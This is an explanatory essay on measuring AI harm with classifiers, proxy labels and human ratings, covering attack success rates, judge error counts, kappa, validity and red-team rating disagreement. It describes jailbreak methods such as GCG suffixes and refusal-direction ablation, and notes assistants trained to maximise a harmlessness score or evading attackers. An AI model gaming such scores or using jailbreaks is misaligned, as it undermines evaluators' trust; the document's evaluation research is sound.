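# Text Classifiers and Proxy Labels as Measures of Harm in AI Evaluation

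## What does it mean to measure harm with a text classifier?

A text classifier is a computer model that sorts text into categories. In AI evaluation, the categories are usually "harmful" and "not harmful", and the text is a response to a user from a chatbot or another language model. Developers and researchers use classifiers because they have far more responses than people can read. They run the classifier on the responses and report the share it marks as harmful.

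The classifier learned from examples that people had labelled by answering a specific question, such as whether a comment was rude or whether an attempt to make an AI misbehave had worked. It can therefore detect harm only through those labels. The *target harm* is the harm that researchers want to measure, defined precisely enough that someone could decide whether a given case counts. A *proxy label* is an available label that they use in its place. A rudeness rating may be a decent proxy for one target harm and useless for another, so a classifier's rate is weak evidence of the target harm until someone has compared the label with it.

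### Red teaming and the attack success rate

Many of the labels come from red teaming. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as organised testing to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of AI developers. With language models, this mostly means writing prompts to draw out something the model should not produce, such as bomb-making instructions or a fake news story. The red-teamer may be a person or another model. A *jailbreak* is a trick that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

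Red-teamers usually sum up their results as an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. A *judge* is any procedure that makes that decision. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an ASR. To judge attacks, 39 of the papers used classifiers, 35 used prompted language models, 14 used word lists, and only 13 used people. The word-list method looks for phrases of refusal and counts any response without one as a success. The numbers overlap because many papers combined methods.

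Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the rate down in a way that shows what is missing from it. Take n harmful requests P₁ to Pₙ and the system's responses R₁ to Rₙ. The judge J gives each response a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, and

ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁, P₁) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)].

In addition to J, they define a second function, s, which represents the true criterion of success as a perfect adjudicator would apply it. Nobody has direct access to s, but the goal of a study is to estimate the probability that s equals 1 over the whole range of relevant requests. Statisticians call this probability the *estimand*, the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. The ASR estimates it using J in place of s and a particular set of requests in place of the whole range.

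Two rates with the same name can have different estimands. Suppose a request draws a harmful response once in every hundred tries. A study that tries it once has a 1% chance of recording a success, while a study that tries it 392 times and counts any harmful response as a success has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison in which one jailbreak scored 89% on the best of 392 responses per request and its rival scored 31% on a single response.

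AI companies report measures similar to the ASR in their system cards, the safety reports released with new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts to which the model's response did not facilitate the requested harm. It was 94.67% for the model on its own and 99.53% on the company's consumer site, where extra instructions steer the model. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly, and many of the failing responses discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", based on whether responses follow OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI built that test from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Neither company's rate measures how often ordinary users receive a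 harmful response.

### How people make a classifier

To make a classifier, people first read texts and label them. The labels may be yes or no, or a grade. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), for example, crowdworkers rated from 0 to 4 how well they had made an AI assistant "say something bad". A developer then trains a model on the labelled texts. The model produces a score for each text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to bring the scores closer to the labels. After enough training, the model can score text that nobody has labelled. The score reflects whatever in the wording went along with the label in the training examples, which may be what the labellers had in mind or something that merely tended to appear with it.

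A score is not yet a yes or no. Someone has to choose a threshold and flag everything above it. Perspective API, a widely used service that scores online comments for "toxicity", returns a number between 0 and 1, and its users have generally put their cutoff somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. Nothing in the number itself favours one over the other. (According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on December 31, 2026, so some studies will soon have to replace their instrument.)

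The choice of threshold can greatly change the attack success rate (ASR). Wan and colleagues had a language model rate the same set of responses from 1 to 5. The ASR was 4.6% when they counted a 3 or above as a successful attack, but 1.3% when they counted only a 5, as some papers do. With a different prompt and a scale from 0 to 10, the ASR varied only from 5.6% to 6.2% because the judge gave nearly every response a 0 or a 10. A reader who sees only the final rate cannot tell how much it depends on the threshold.

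### Counting a judge's errors

Researchers test a judge by comparing its output with *reference labels*, which people usually assign using a written criterion. The comparison produces four counts. The counts below come from a study by Wan and colleagues, who attacked two open-weight Llama models with 520 harmful requests each. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses by hand, and the team also ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on them.

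| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 13 | 45 | 58 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 35 | 947 | 982 |
| Total | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

The standard measures are all ratios of these counts.

- *Recall*, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of truly harmful cases that the judge flags: 13 of 48, or 27%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the judge flags: 45 of 992, or 4.5%.
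- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful: 13 of 58, or 22%.
- *Prevalence* is the true share of harmful cases in a stated population. In these 1,040 responses it is 48 of 1,040, or 4.6%.

People often confuse recall with precision. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the judge's flags are wrong more often where harm is rarer, because there are more harmless cases to flag by mistake.

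Simple agreement flatters this classifier. It matches the reference label on 960 of the 1,040 responses, or 92.3%, but a judge that never flagged anything would match on 95.4%. *Kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each flagged at their actual rate but without regard to the text, which here is 90.3%, and measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

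kappa = (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903) ≈ 0.21.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The best judge in the same study, a language model whose prompt spelled out the criteria, reached 0.81.

A classifier can get the overall rate of harm about right even when most of its flags are wrong and it misses most of the harmful responses. The classifier in the table flagged 5.6% of the responses, and 4.6% were actually harmful. The two rates are close because it missed 35 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 45 harmless ones, and these errors nearly cancelled. We should not expect errors to cancel in the same way elsewhere.

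"Truly harmful" is also shorthand, meaning harmful according to the reference label. In this case, one person gave all the labels. Wan and colleagues treat them as an explicit point of reference rather than as the truth, and mention that the annotator could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. If the reference label is itself a proxy, high recall shows only that the classifier reproduces the proxy well.

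### Four levels of measurement

Social scientists have dealt with this sort of problem for decades, since they too measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme from political science to generative AI. It has four levels:

1. The *background concept* is the broad idea, with all the meanings that different people attach to it.
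2. The *systematized concept* is a precise definition, which picks out some of those meanings and ties them to things one can observe.
3. The *measurement instruments* are the procedures that produce the numbers, including classifiers, guidelines for annotators and rules for adding up scores.
4. The *measurements* are the numbers.

Their running example is text that demeans social groups. This broad idea could cover any group and many sorts of insult. To make it precise, a researcher might choose particular groups, such as women and people with disabilities, and list the patterns of language that count as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The measure would be the number of times these patterns occur in a response. The researcher still needs an instrument for counting the patterns, which could be trained annotators. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating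 Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) suggest a classifier that looks for each pattern, with its yes-or-no labels as the measurements.

Keeping the levels apart matters because errors at different levels need different remedies. A study may apply a poor definition perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this definition without error, but the resulting rate would be worthless as a measure of safety. A study may also have a sensible definition but an instrument that applies it badly. Recall and the false positive rate can reveal this second fault, but not the first.

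Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a measurement instrument. Wan and colleagues' review of 76 red-teaming papers supports this. Five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that did the judging.

A proxy label enters at the third level. In an orderly process, a researcher writes a definition of harm, turns it into guidelines, has people label texts by those guidelines, and trains a classifier on the labels. With a proxy label, the researcher instead trains the classifier on labels that somebody collected earlier, under another definition or none. The classifier then applies the old definition, if there was one, even if the new study defines harm differently.

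To describe this gap, *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the outcome people care about but cannot observe, and Y for the label a model learns to predict in its place. For example, Y* might be a patient's medical need and Y the cost of their care. The usual test compares a model's predictions with Y, so a model can score well even if Y is a poor proxy for Y*.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses a real medical example, the models that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The models should have prioritised patients with the greatest needs, but they predicted costs instead. Cost depends on access to care as well as need. Black patients had less access on average, so their past costs were lower than those of white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were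 Black. Researchers compared the predictions with patients' actual health and found that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally ill, a problem that more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed.

### A hypothetical case: the health-advice chatbot

A hypothetical developer runs a chatbot that answers health questions and wants to know how often its advice leads users to delay care they need. The developer has no data on what users do after they close the chat, but it does have a classifier that someone else trained on red-teamers' ratings of whether an AI "said something bad". It could easily run the classifier over last month's conversations and report the share flagged as the rate of harmful advice.

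In terms of the four levels, the background concept is harm from health advice, which could include needless worry or a wrong dose as well as delayed care. The developer has narrowed it to delayed care, but that needs a more precise definition before anyone could judge whether a conversation counts. It could be defined as a case in which the user had symptoms for which a clinician would have recommended care within a certain time, and the chatbot's advice caused the user to seek care later than that or not at all. The estimand would then be the share of one month's conversations that lead to such a delay. The instrument is the borrowed classifier, and the measurements are its flags.

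Between a red-teamer's rating and a user's delayed visit to a doctor there are at least six steps.

1. The rating has to reflect what was wrong with the text. Red-teamers rate the outcome of their own attacks, and another reader might see the same response differently.
2. The classifier has to reproduce the ratings. It does so imperfectly, and then a threshold turns its score into a flag.
3. The classifier has to work on the chatbot's conversations. Its training examples came from people trying to provoke a different AI, while the chatbot's users are asking about a rash or a pain in the chest.
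4. "Something bad" has to coincide with bad advice. For this target harm, bad advice is advice to wait, given to someone who should not. Whether it was bad depends on the user's age, history and symptoms, and the user may not have typed all of those in.
5. The user has to act on the advice, which means reading it, believing it and deciding to wait.
6. The wait has to be a delay that the advice caused. Some users would have waited anyway.

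The last step is difficult even with good records. Guerdan and colleagues point out that, for decisions in general, data show only the outcome of the option someone chose. To say that advice delayed a visit, the developer needs some idea of when the same user, or a similar one, would have made the visit if they had not received the advice.

A classifier's score can overstate or understate the harm a response does. If the chatbot swore at a user with a mild cold, the classifier would probably flag the response, even though it didn't delay any necessary care. If a user reported an ache in the left arm and some sweating, and the chatbot replied warmly and in good English that it sounded like a strained muscle and that a night's rest should help, the response could do serious damage. But a classifier trained on red-teamers' ratings may well give that response a perfect score, because it has little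 in common with the things red-teamers try to make an AI say.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) reviews 791 measures from research on AI ethics and distinguishes the system attribute that each one measures from the hazard the attribute might create and the harm to people that might follow. In a lending model, for example, the distribution of approvals is an attribute, an unequal distribution is a hazard, and somebody not getting a loan is a harm. For the chatbot, the attribute is the resemblance between its responses and text that red-teamers rated as bad. The hazard is that it might advise a user with urgent symptoms to wait, and the harm is the resulting delay in care. The developer's classifier measures only the attribute, so the hazard and the harm have to be inferred.

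### Kinds of validity

Whether the inference is sound is a question of *validity*, roughly the extent to which a measure captures what its users say it does. Jacobs and Wallach explain that some fields treat content, construct and criterion validity as separate, while others put all of them under construct validity. They also stress that validity comes in degrees and that no single test can establish it.

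*Content validity* is the degree to which a measure covers the whole concept, not just the part that is easy to capture. A classifier that detects insults and drug recipes but never false reassurance would have low content validity as a measure of harm from the chatbot.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure tracks the concept it is said to measure. *Convergent* evidence of validity is agreement with other measures of the same concept. For example, the classifier should tend to flag the conversations in which clinicians who read the same text find dangerous advice to wait. *Discriminant* evidence is that the measure agrees with measures of other concepts no more than the real connection between the concepts would explain. If the classifier's flags followed the user's bad language more closely than they followed the clinicians' findings, the classifier would be measuring something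 other than dangerous advice.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) applies a classic validity test to AI safety benchmarks, which are sets of test prompts. Scores for one category of harm, such as physical harm, should agree across benchmarks more closely than scores for different categories agree within the same benchmark. Four of ten categories passed, all by small margins.

Convergent evidence is only as good as the other measure used for comparison. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Several of these scores use arrests as a proxy for crimes, so they will tend to agree with one another, which hides the flaw they share. Likewise, the chatbot's developer would learn little if a second classifier, also trained on red-team ratings, flagged the same conversations.

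*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a measure predicts an outcome observed independently of it. For AI evaluation, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames the predictive version as whether a score predicts how the system performs in real-world deployment. Wallach and colleagues argue that an instrument valid enough in one context may not be in another, so its users have to check again for each new deployment. For the chatbot, the test would be whether users in flagged conversations went on to delay necessary care more often than users in unflagged ones. Rereading the conversations cannot show this, so the developer would have to find out from the users or their doctors who waited and for how long.

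## What does a human rating of attack success record?

The hypothetical chatbot developer borrowed a classifier trained on red-teamers' ratings. The best-known such ratings come from Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, who collected 38,961 attacks on AI assistants from 324 crowdworkers in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. They released the data partly so that others could use it to build harm classifiers. Current models have near-perfect pass rates on prompts like these, so the labels are now more interesting than the attacks.

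### The red-teaming task

Each worker held a conversation with an assistant, usually one to four turns long, and tried to make it "behave badly" and "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The instructions suggested some topics but otherwise left the attack to the worker. After each message, the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated their own success from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful").

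Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" for the workers because they thought the concept was too complex and subjective, so they relied on the workers' own judgment. The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more 0s than 4s, and workers reported success in about 35% of attacks.

Attackers who rate their own attacks compare the response with what they wanted. Suppose one worker wants an insult, gets a mild one, and rates it 4. Another wants instructions for making a poison, gets two vague but accurate hints, and rates them 1. The second response may well be more harmful. Attackers may also be poor judges of their own work. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which 17 people rated responses for harmfulness on a five-point scale. The researchers discarded each person's ratings of responses to their own prompts to avoid bias.

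### How far other readers agreed

To check whether other people would give the same ratings, Ganguli and colleagues drew 1,000 transcripts, 500 from each of two assistants, and had three more workers answer the same question about each one. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers on the full scale. It rose to 0.49 when the team counted only a 3 or 4 as success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. They called this "poor to fair agreement".

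If raters call 35% of attacks successful, two people rating at random at that rate would agree on 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5% of transcripts. A kappa of 0.49 corresponds to agreement on 0.545 + 0.49 × 0.455, or about 77%, so two raters would disagree on nearly one transcript in four about whether the attack had worked at all. Even a classifier that always matched the majority view would often be marked wrong if it were checked against one person's labels.

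Much of the disagreement was over degree. Fleiss's kappa counts a 3 versus a 4 as the same disagreement as a 0 versus a 4, which is why agreement improved so much when the team reduced the scale to two values. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that researchers often use weighted measures for graded scales, so that near misses count for less. Excluding the attacker's own rating changed agreement less, so self-assessment was probably not the main problem. Three outsiders who read the same transcript and answered the same question still differed a good deal.

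### Pairwise choices and the harmlessness model

The choices between two responses are a different label from the 0–4 rating, and it was these choices that Ganguli and colleagues used to train a model to score harm. They called it a harmlessness preference model. It gives each response a score s, with higher scores for less harmful responses. In the usual method for training such a model, the probability that people find response A less harmful than response B is

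P(A less harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the workers' choices. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability unchanged. The choices alone therefore cannot determine the score at which a response becomes harmful. The workers also compared only responses to the same message, so comparing scores across conversations relies on the model generalising correctly.

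The less harmful of two responses may still be very harmful. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains pairwise choices from red-teaming and which developers have used to train more than 200 models. They read about 4,200 of the responses that workers had preferred as less harmful and judged 43.7% of them harmful, picked only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the assistant had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. Only 11.8% were desirable responses that refused the request or explained why it was a bad idea.

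People also disagreed about the choices themselves. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of its wider data collection, reports average agreement of about 63% between its researchers and its crowdworkers, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

Ganguli and colleagues then had two measures of each attack, the worker's self-rating and the harmlessness score of the assistant's worst response. They used both to compare four kinds of assistant, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

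- a plain language model, given one example conversation;
- the same model, given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a "rejection sampling" assistant, which generated 16 responses and showed the worker the two with the best harmlessness scores;
- an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here means training it to produce responses that the preference model scores highly.

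The self-ratings showed no clear trend with model size for any of the four model types, but the RLHF assistants' harmlessness scores rose steadily with size.

The trend in the scores is weaker evidence of reduced harm than it seems, because the RLHF assistants' training maximised the same kind of score. The larger assistants had also trained against larger preference models. A better score shows that the training raised the score, but not necessarily that people would find the responses less harmful. The self-ratings might have confirmed that they would, but did not.

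This does not prove that the larger assistants were no safer. The self-ratings are noisy, and workers may have counted weaker results as successes when an assistant was harder to attack. Across the whole dataset, attacks that workers rated as more successful tended to have worse harmlessness scores, although the scores varied widely at every rating. By both measures, the rejection sampling assistants were hard to attack. The self-ratings are useful here because the harmlessness model had chosen these assistants' responses, so its scores were not an independent check. The team's impression was that these assistants tended to be harmless by being evasive.

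### When is disagreement an error?

A low kappa does not show why people disagreed. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* uses "error" only for labels given for invalid reasons, such as a misread instruction or a slip, and treats other variation as legitimate. Telling the two apart requires re-examining the cases. *ToxiREX* (2026), which presents a dataset of toxic comments, did this and sorted the disagreements into five categories: errors, differences of perspective, disagreements that followed from an earlier disagreement, disagreements in which both answers were correct, and disagreements that fit none of these.

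Some disagreement is clearly due to error. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examines 91 conversations on which most human raters and most of a panel of language models reached different verdicts about intent. One recurring cause was that human raters treated overlapping categories as mutually exclusive. For example, they did not label a conversation as non-violent crime because they had already labeled it as financial harm, although it could be both. Better training would probably reduce such mistakes.

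Careful raters also disagree. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Safety experts also labelled each conversation, and they disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of them.

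In 30% of conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Momentary slips probably don't explain this imbalance, because with 104 raters they should mostly cancel out, and any that remained should push the majority in both directions. The rating rule should also have made the crowd strict, since a single "yes" to any of the detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation and so on counted as a verdict of unsafe. The two groups seem to have applied different standards. The experts, who define the guidelines for raters, are the better reference if the target harm is a breach of the company's policy, but the crowd is better if the target is whatever the public would find unsafe.

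The crowd raters also disagreed with one another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits a separate model to each DICES rater's labels to infer what that person treats as unsafe, and finds systematic differences in priorities between demographic groups. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincerely held beliefs from noise.

Expert raters do not necessarily agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health AI, attributes their disagreement to different clinical philosophies. If one clinician thinks a response is dangerous and another thinks it is good practice, averaging their ratings gives a middling score that neither would agree with.

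### Raters who disagree with themselves

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They chose the prompts to include many borderline cases. Raters disagreed most about prompts designed to be of moderate to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% with interactions between traits, so knowing these traits helps little in predicting a person's rating.

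Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked in these ratings for cases where the same person had rated two prompts with the same meaning. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a close rewording of it. In another dataset, a rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

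They sort such responses by how much each reveals about the rater's values. *Non-attitudes* reveal the least, because the person has no opinion and answers only because the form requires it. *Constructed preferences* are views formed on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. *Measurement artifacts* come from faults in the procedure, such as a confusing task, and *genuine preferences* stay stable when the question is repeated. Repeating questions can expose many of the unstable answers, but it can't show that two people consistently understand "harmful" in different ways.

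Rater inconsistency does more than add noise around the right average. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A majority label can therefore depend on which raters the researchers keep, though the consistent raters weren't necessarily right.

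### Cases with more than one right answer

A careful, consistent rater may still find two answers equally reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. It can come from ambiguity, when the rater lacks the context needed to decide, or from vagueness, when the property being rated is incompletely defined. Both can arise when raters see only a transcript and are given no definition of "harmful".

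Most rating tasks make people pick one answer, which is called *forced choice*. The alternative is to let them mark every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a *response set*. Forced choice loses information. In a made-up example, two groups of 100 raters each read a different response, and in each group 40 vote "harmful" and 60 "harmless".

| What the raters believe | Group A | Group B |
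|---|---|---|
| Only "harmful" is reasonable | 40 | 0 |
| Either answer is reasonable | 0 | 80 |
| Only "harmless" is reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| Forced votes for "harmful" | 40 | 40 |

In group B, half of the 80 undecided raters happened to vote "harmful". Both groups cast the same votes, but 80 people in group B could accept that the response is harmful, compared with 40 in group A. A company that wanted to block anything most people could reasonably consider harmful would block the response that group B read and allow the one that group A read. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many patterns of belief fit the same forced-choice votes unless raters are told what to do when several answers seem right.

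This affects which automated judge a study uses. Across 11 rating tasks and eight language models acting as judges, the team found that choosing the judge that best matched forced-choice labels could give results as much as 30% worse than choosing with response sets. On a toxicity task, the best model by the response-set standard ranked seventh of eight by the usual one. The team had no response sets from the human raters and reconstructed them under a range of assumptions about how people settle undecided cases, so the size of the effect with real raters is uncertain.

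Their remedy takes little work where it can be used. Researchers can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. The middle values on the 0–4 scale for attack success were grades of success, but a rater who could not decide might also have chosen a 2. The score doesn't distinguish that case from a half-successful attack.

### Can averages rescue noisy ratings?

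Defenders of human ratings have a good reply to much of this, which is that nobody need rely on a single rating. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that averages over several raters are more reliable than individual ratings, so studies that use averages but report agreement between individuals undersell their data. A standard formula from psychometrics, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the gain. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over k raters is

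R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If we treat the reviewers' kappa of 0.55 as r, which is reasonable for yes-or-no ratings, the formula gives 1.65 / 2.10, or about 0.79, for three reviewers together. That is respectable, but the formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all three mistake a confident but useless recipe for a working one, averaging their ratings won't correct the error. Only 1,000 of the 38,961 attacks had reviewers, and the rest were rated only by the attacker.

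Raters can agree on coarse comparisons even when they use the scale very differently. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, had four raters whose median harm ratings for the prompts ranged from 2 to 4. They still ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. But agreement on whether individual responses were harmful was low, with an average kappa of 0.31, so agreement about categories doesn't guarantee agreement about individual cases.

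Labels can also be good enough to train on even when raters disagree. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected new human labels for prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and the raters' kappa was 0.55. A classifier trained on these labels had a slightly higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than one trained on the original labels for the same prompts (0.811 against 0.800).

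The red-team dataset is also large, with at least 1,151 attacks on each size and kind of assistant. For that many independent attacks with a 35% success rate, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points. But the attacks were not independent, because about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of them, and some workers were much more successful than others. Ganguli and colleagues reran the analysis with adjustments for each worker, how harmful the attack was meant to be, and which platform the worker came from, and their main comparisons held.

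### From a rating to a claim about harm

A transcript rated 4 shows that the assistant can produce an output that at least one person considered bad. That may be enough for a developer looking for faults to fix, who can read the transcript directly. The average ratings also support rough comparisons between assistants, provided that everyone followed the same protocol. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to assistants at random and did not tell them which one they were attacking, so it is fair to conclude that rejection sampling made attacks harder. Comparing their 35% with a success rate from another study, which used different workers and instructions, would be much harder to justify.

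The rating does not measure severity. An insult and a set of bomb-making instructions can both earn a 4, since each may be exactly what the attacker wanted. The team also asked workers how harmful the responses were and how actionable, meaning how far someone could act on them. These questions come closer to the harm most people worry about, but the answers gave no clear signal and the team did not report them.

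The ratings also don't show whether anyone could use the output. A rater who doesn't know the subject can count a fluent but empty answer as a successful attack. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. The annotator for Wan and colleagues had the same problem with claims about unfamiliar countries.

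The 35% is the success rate of people paid to attack the assistant on topics they chose themselves, so it also doesn't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Most earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term that starts with a given letter and refers to a given group, changing only the letter and the group. Ordinary conversations would contain a very different mix of requests, mostly from people who want the assistant to behave well.

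The workers gave their ratings as soon as the conversation ended, so the ratings could not reflect any later injury. If an assistant had told someone with chest pain to wait until morning, a worker could have rated that advice a 4 or a 0, regardless of whether anyone waited.

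## Do different judges and benchmarks measure the same harm?

Human raters often disagree about a transcript because they have different ideas of harm. An automated judge applies the same standard throughout a study, but researchers can choose from many judges, whose makers also had different ideas of harm. If two judges produce different harm rates for the same responses, at least one rate is wrong, whatever definition of harm the study intends.

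### Eight judges, one set of responses

Wan and colleagues ran eight judges from earlier papers on the same responses. They took 520 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set, and attacked Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two ways. One attack, GCG, adds a machine-optimised string of characters to the request. The other, refusal-direction ablation, suppresses a pattern inside the model that leads it to refuse. This produced 2,080 responses. The judges were a list of 37 refusal phrases, three classifiers, and four prompts for GPT-4o, two of which stated criteria for harm.

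Only the GCG responses have human labels. In the table, "missed" is the number of the 48 responses labelled harmful that the judge did not flag, and "wrongly flagged" is the number it flagged among the other 992.

| Judge | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, Llama-3 | Kappa | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Word list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
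| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. The 112 on which they split included 39 of the 48 that the annotator considered harmful. The easy cases, on which the judges agreed, were mostly failed attacks, so the success rate depends on the cases they disagreed about.

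Llama-2 was more vulnerable according to one judge, the HarmBench classifier, but Llama-3 was more vulnerable according to another, OpenAI's moderation classifier. The human labels showed little difference between the models. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the gap measured by OpenAI's classifier was statistically significant, and that classifier agreed with the human labels far less than any other judge did. A significance test treats the judge's verdicts as correct, so it can't detect whether the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another.

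The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful responses from Llama-3, and 14 of these answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged 34 responses from Llama-3. The word list classed 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. OpenAI's classifier is given the response without the request, and it seems to have flagged the refusals because they mentioned bombs. It also has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful responses it missed were misinformation.

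The team tried a ninth judge, a classifier of toxic language, and left it out of the comparison. It flagged three responses, none of which was among the 48. Such a classifier can miss instructions for committing a crime because they are usually worded politely.

### Compliance and consequence

A judge can measure whether the model followed the request or whether the output could plausibly hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues call these *instruction compliance* and *harmful consequence*. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. The story more or less complies with the request, but nobody is likely to believe it. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's classifier flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o prompt treated it as parody.

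The human labels combined the two ideas. For serious requests, such as weapons or hacking, the annotator counted any response that agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. For less serious ones, such as fake news or insults, the content had to be plausibly harmful. This rule is sensible, but so are others. A researcher testing whether safety training made a model refuse would care only about compliance, and might regard some of the word list's 27 "wrong" flags as correct. A researcher concerned with injuries would not count a bomb recipe that cannot work.

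One author supplied all these labels, so another annotator or criterion could change the order of the kappas. The GPT-4o prompts also differed in more than format and stated criteria, so we can't tell from the table whether stating criteria raised agreement to 0.81. However, the disagreement among the judges doesn't depend on the annotator.

Compliance is the wrong thing to measure for the hypothetical health chatbot, because its users make legitimate requests that the developer wants it to answer.

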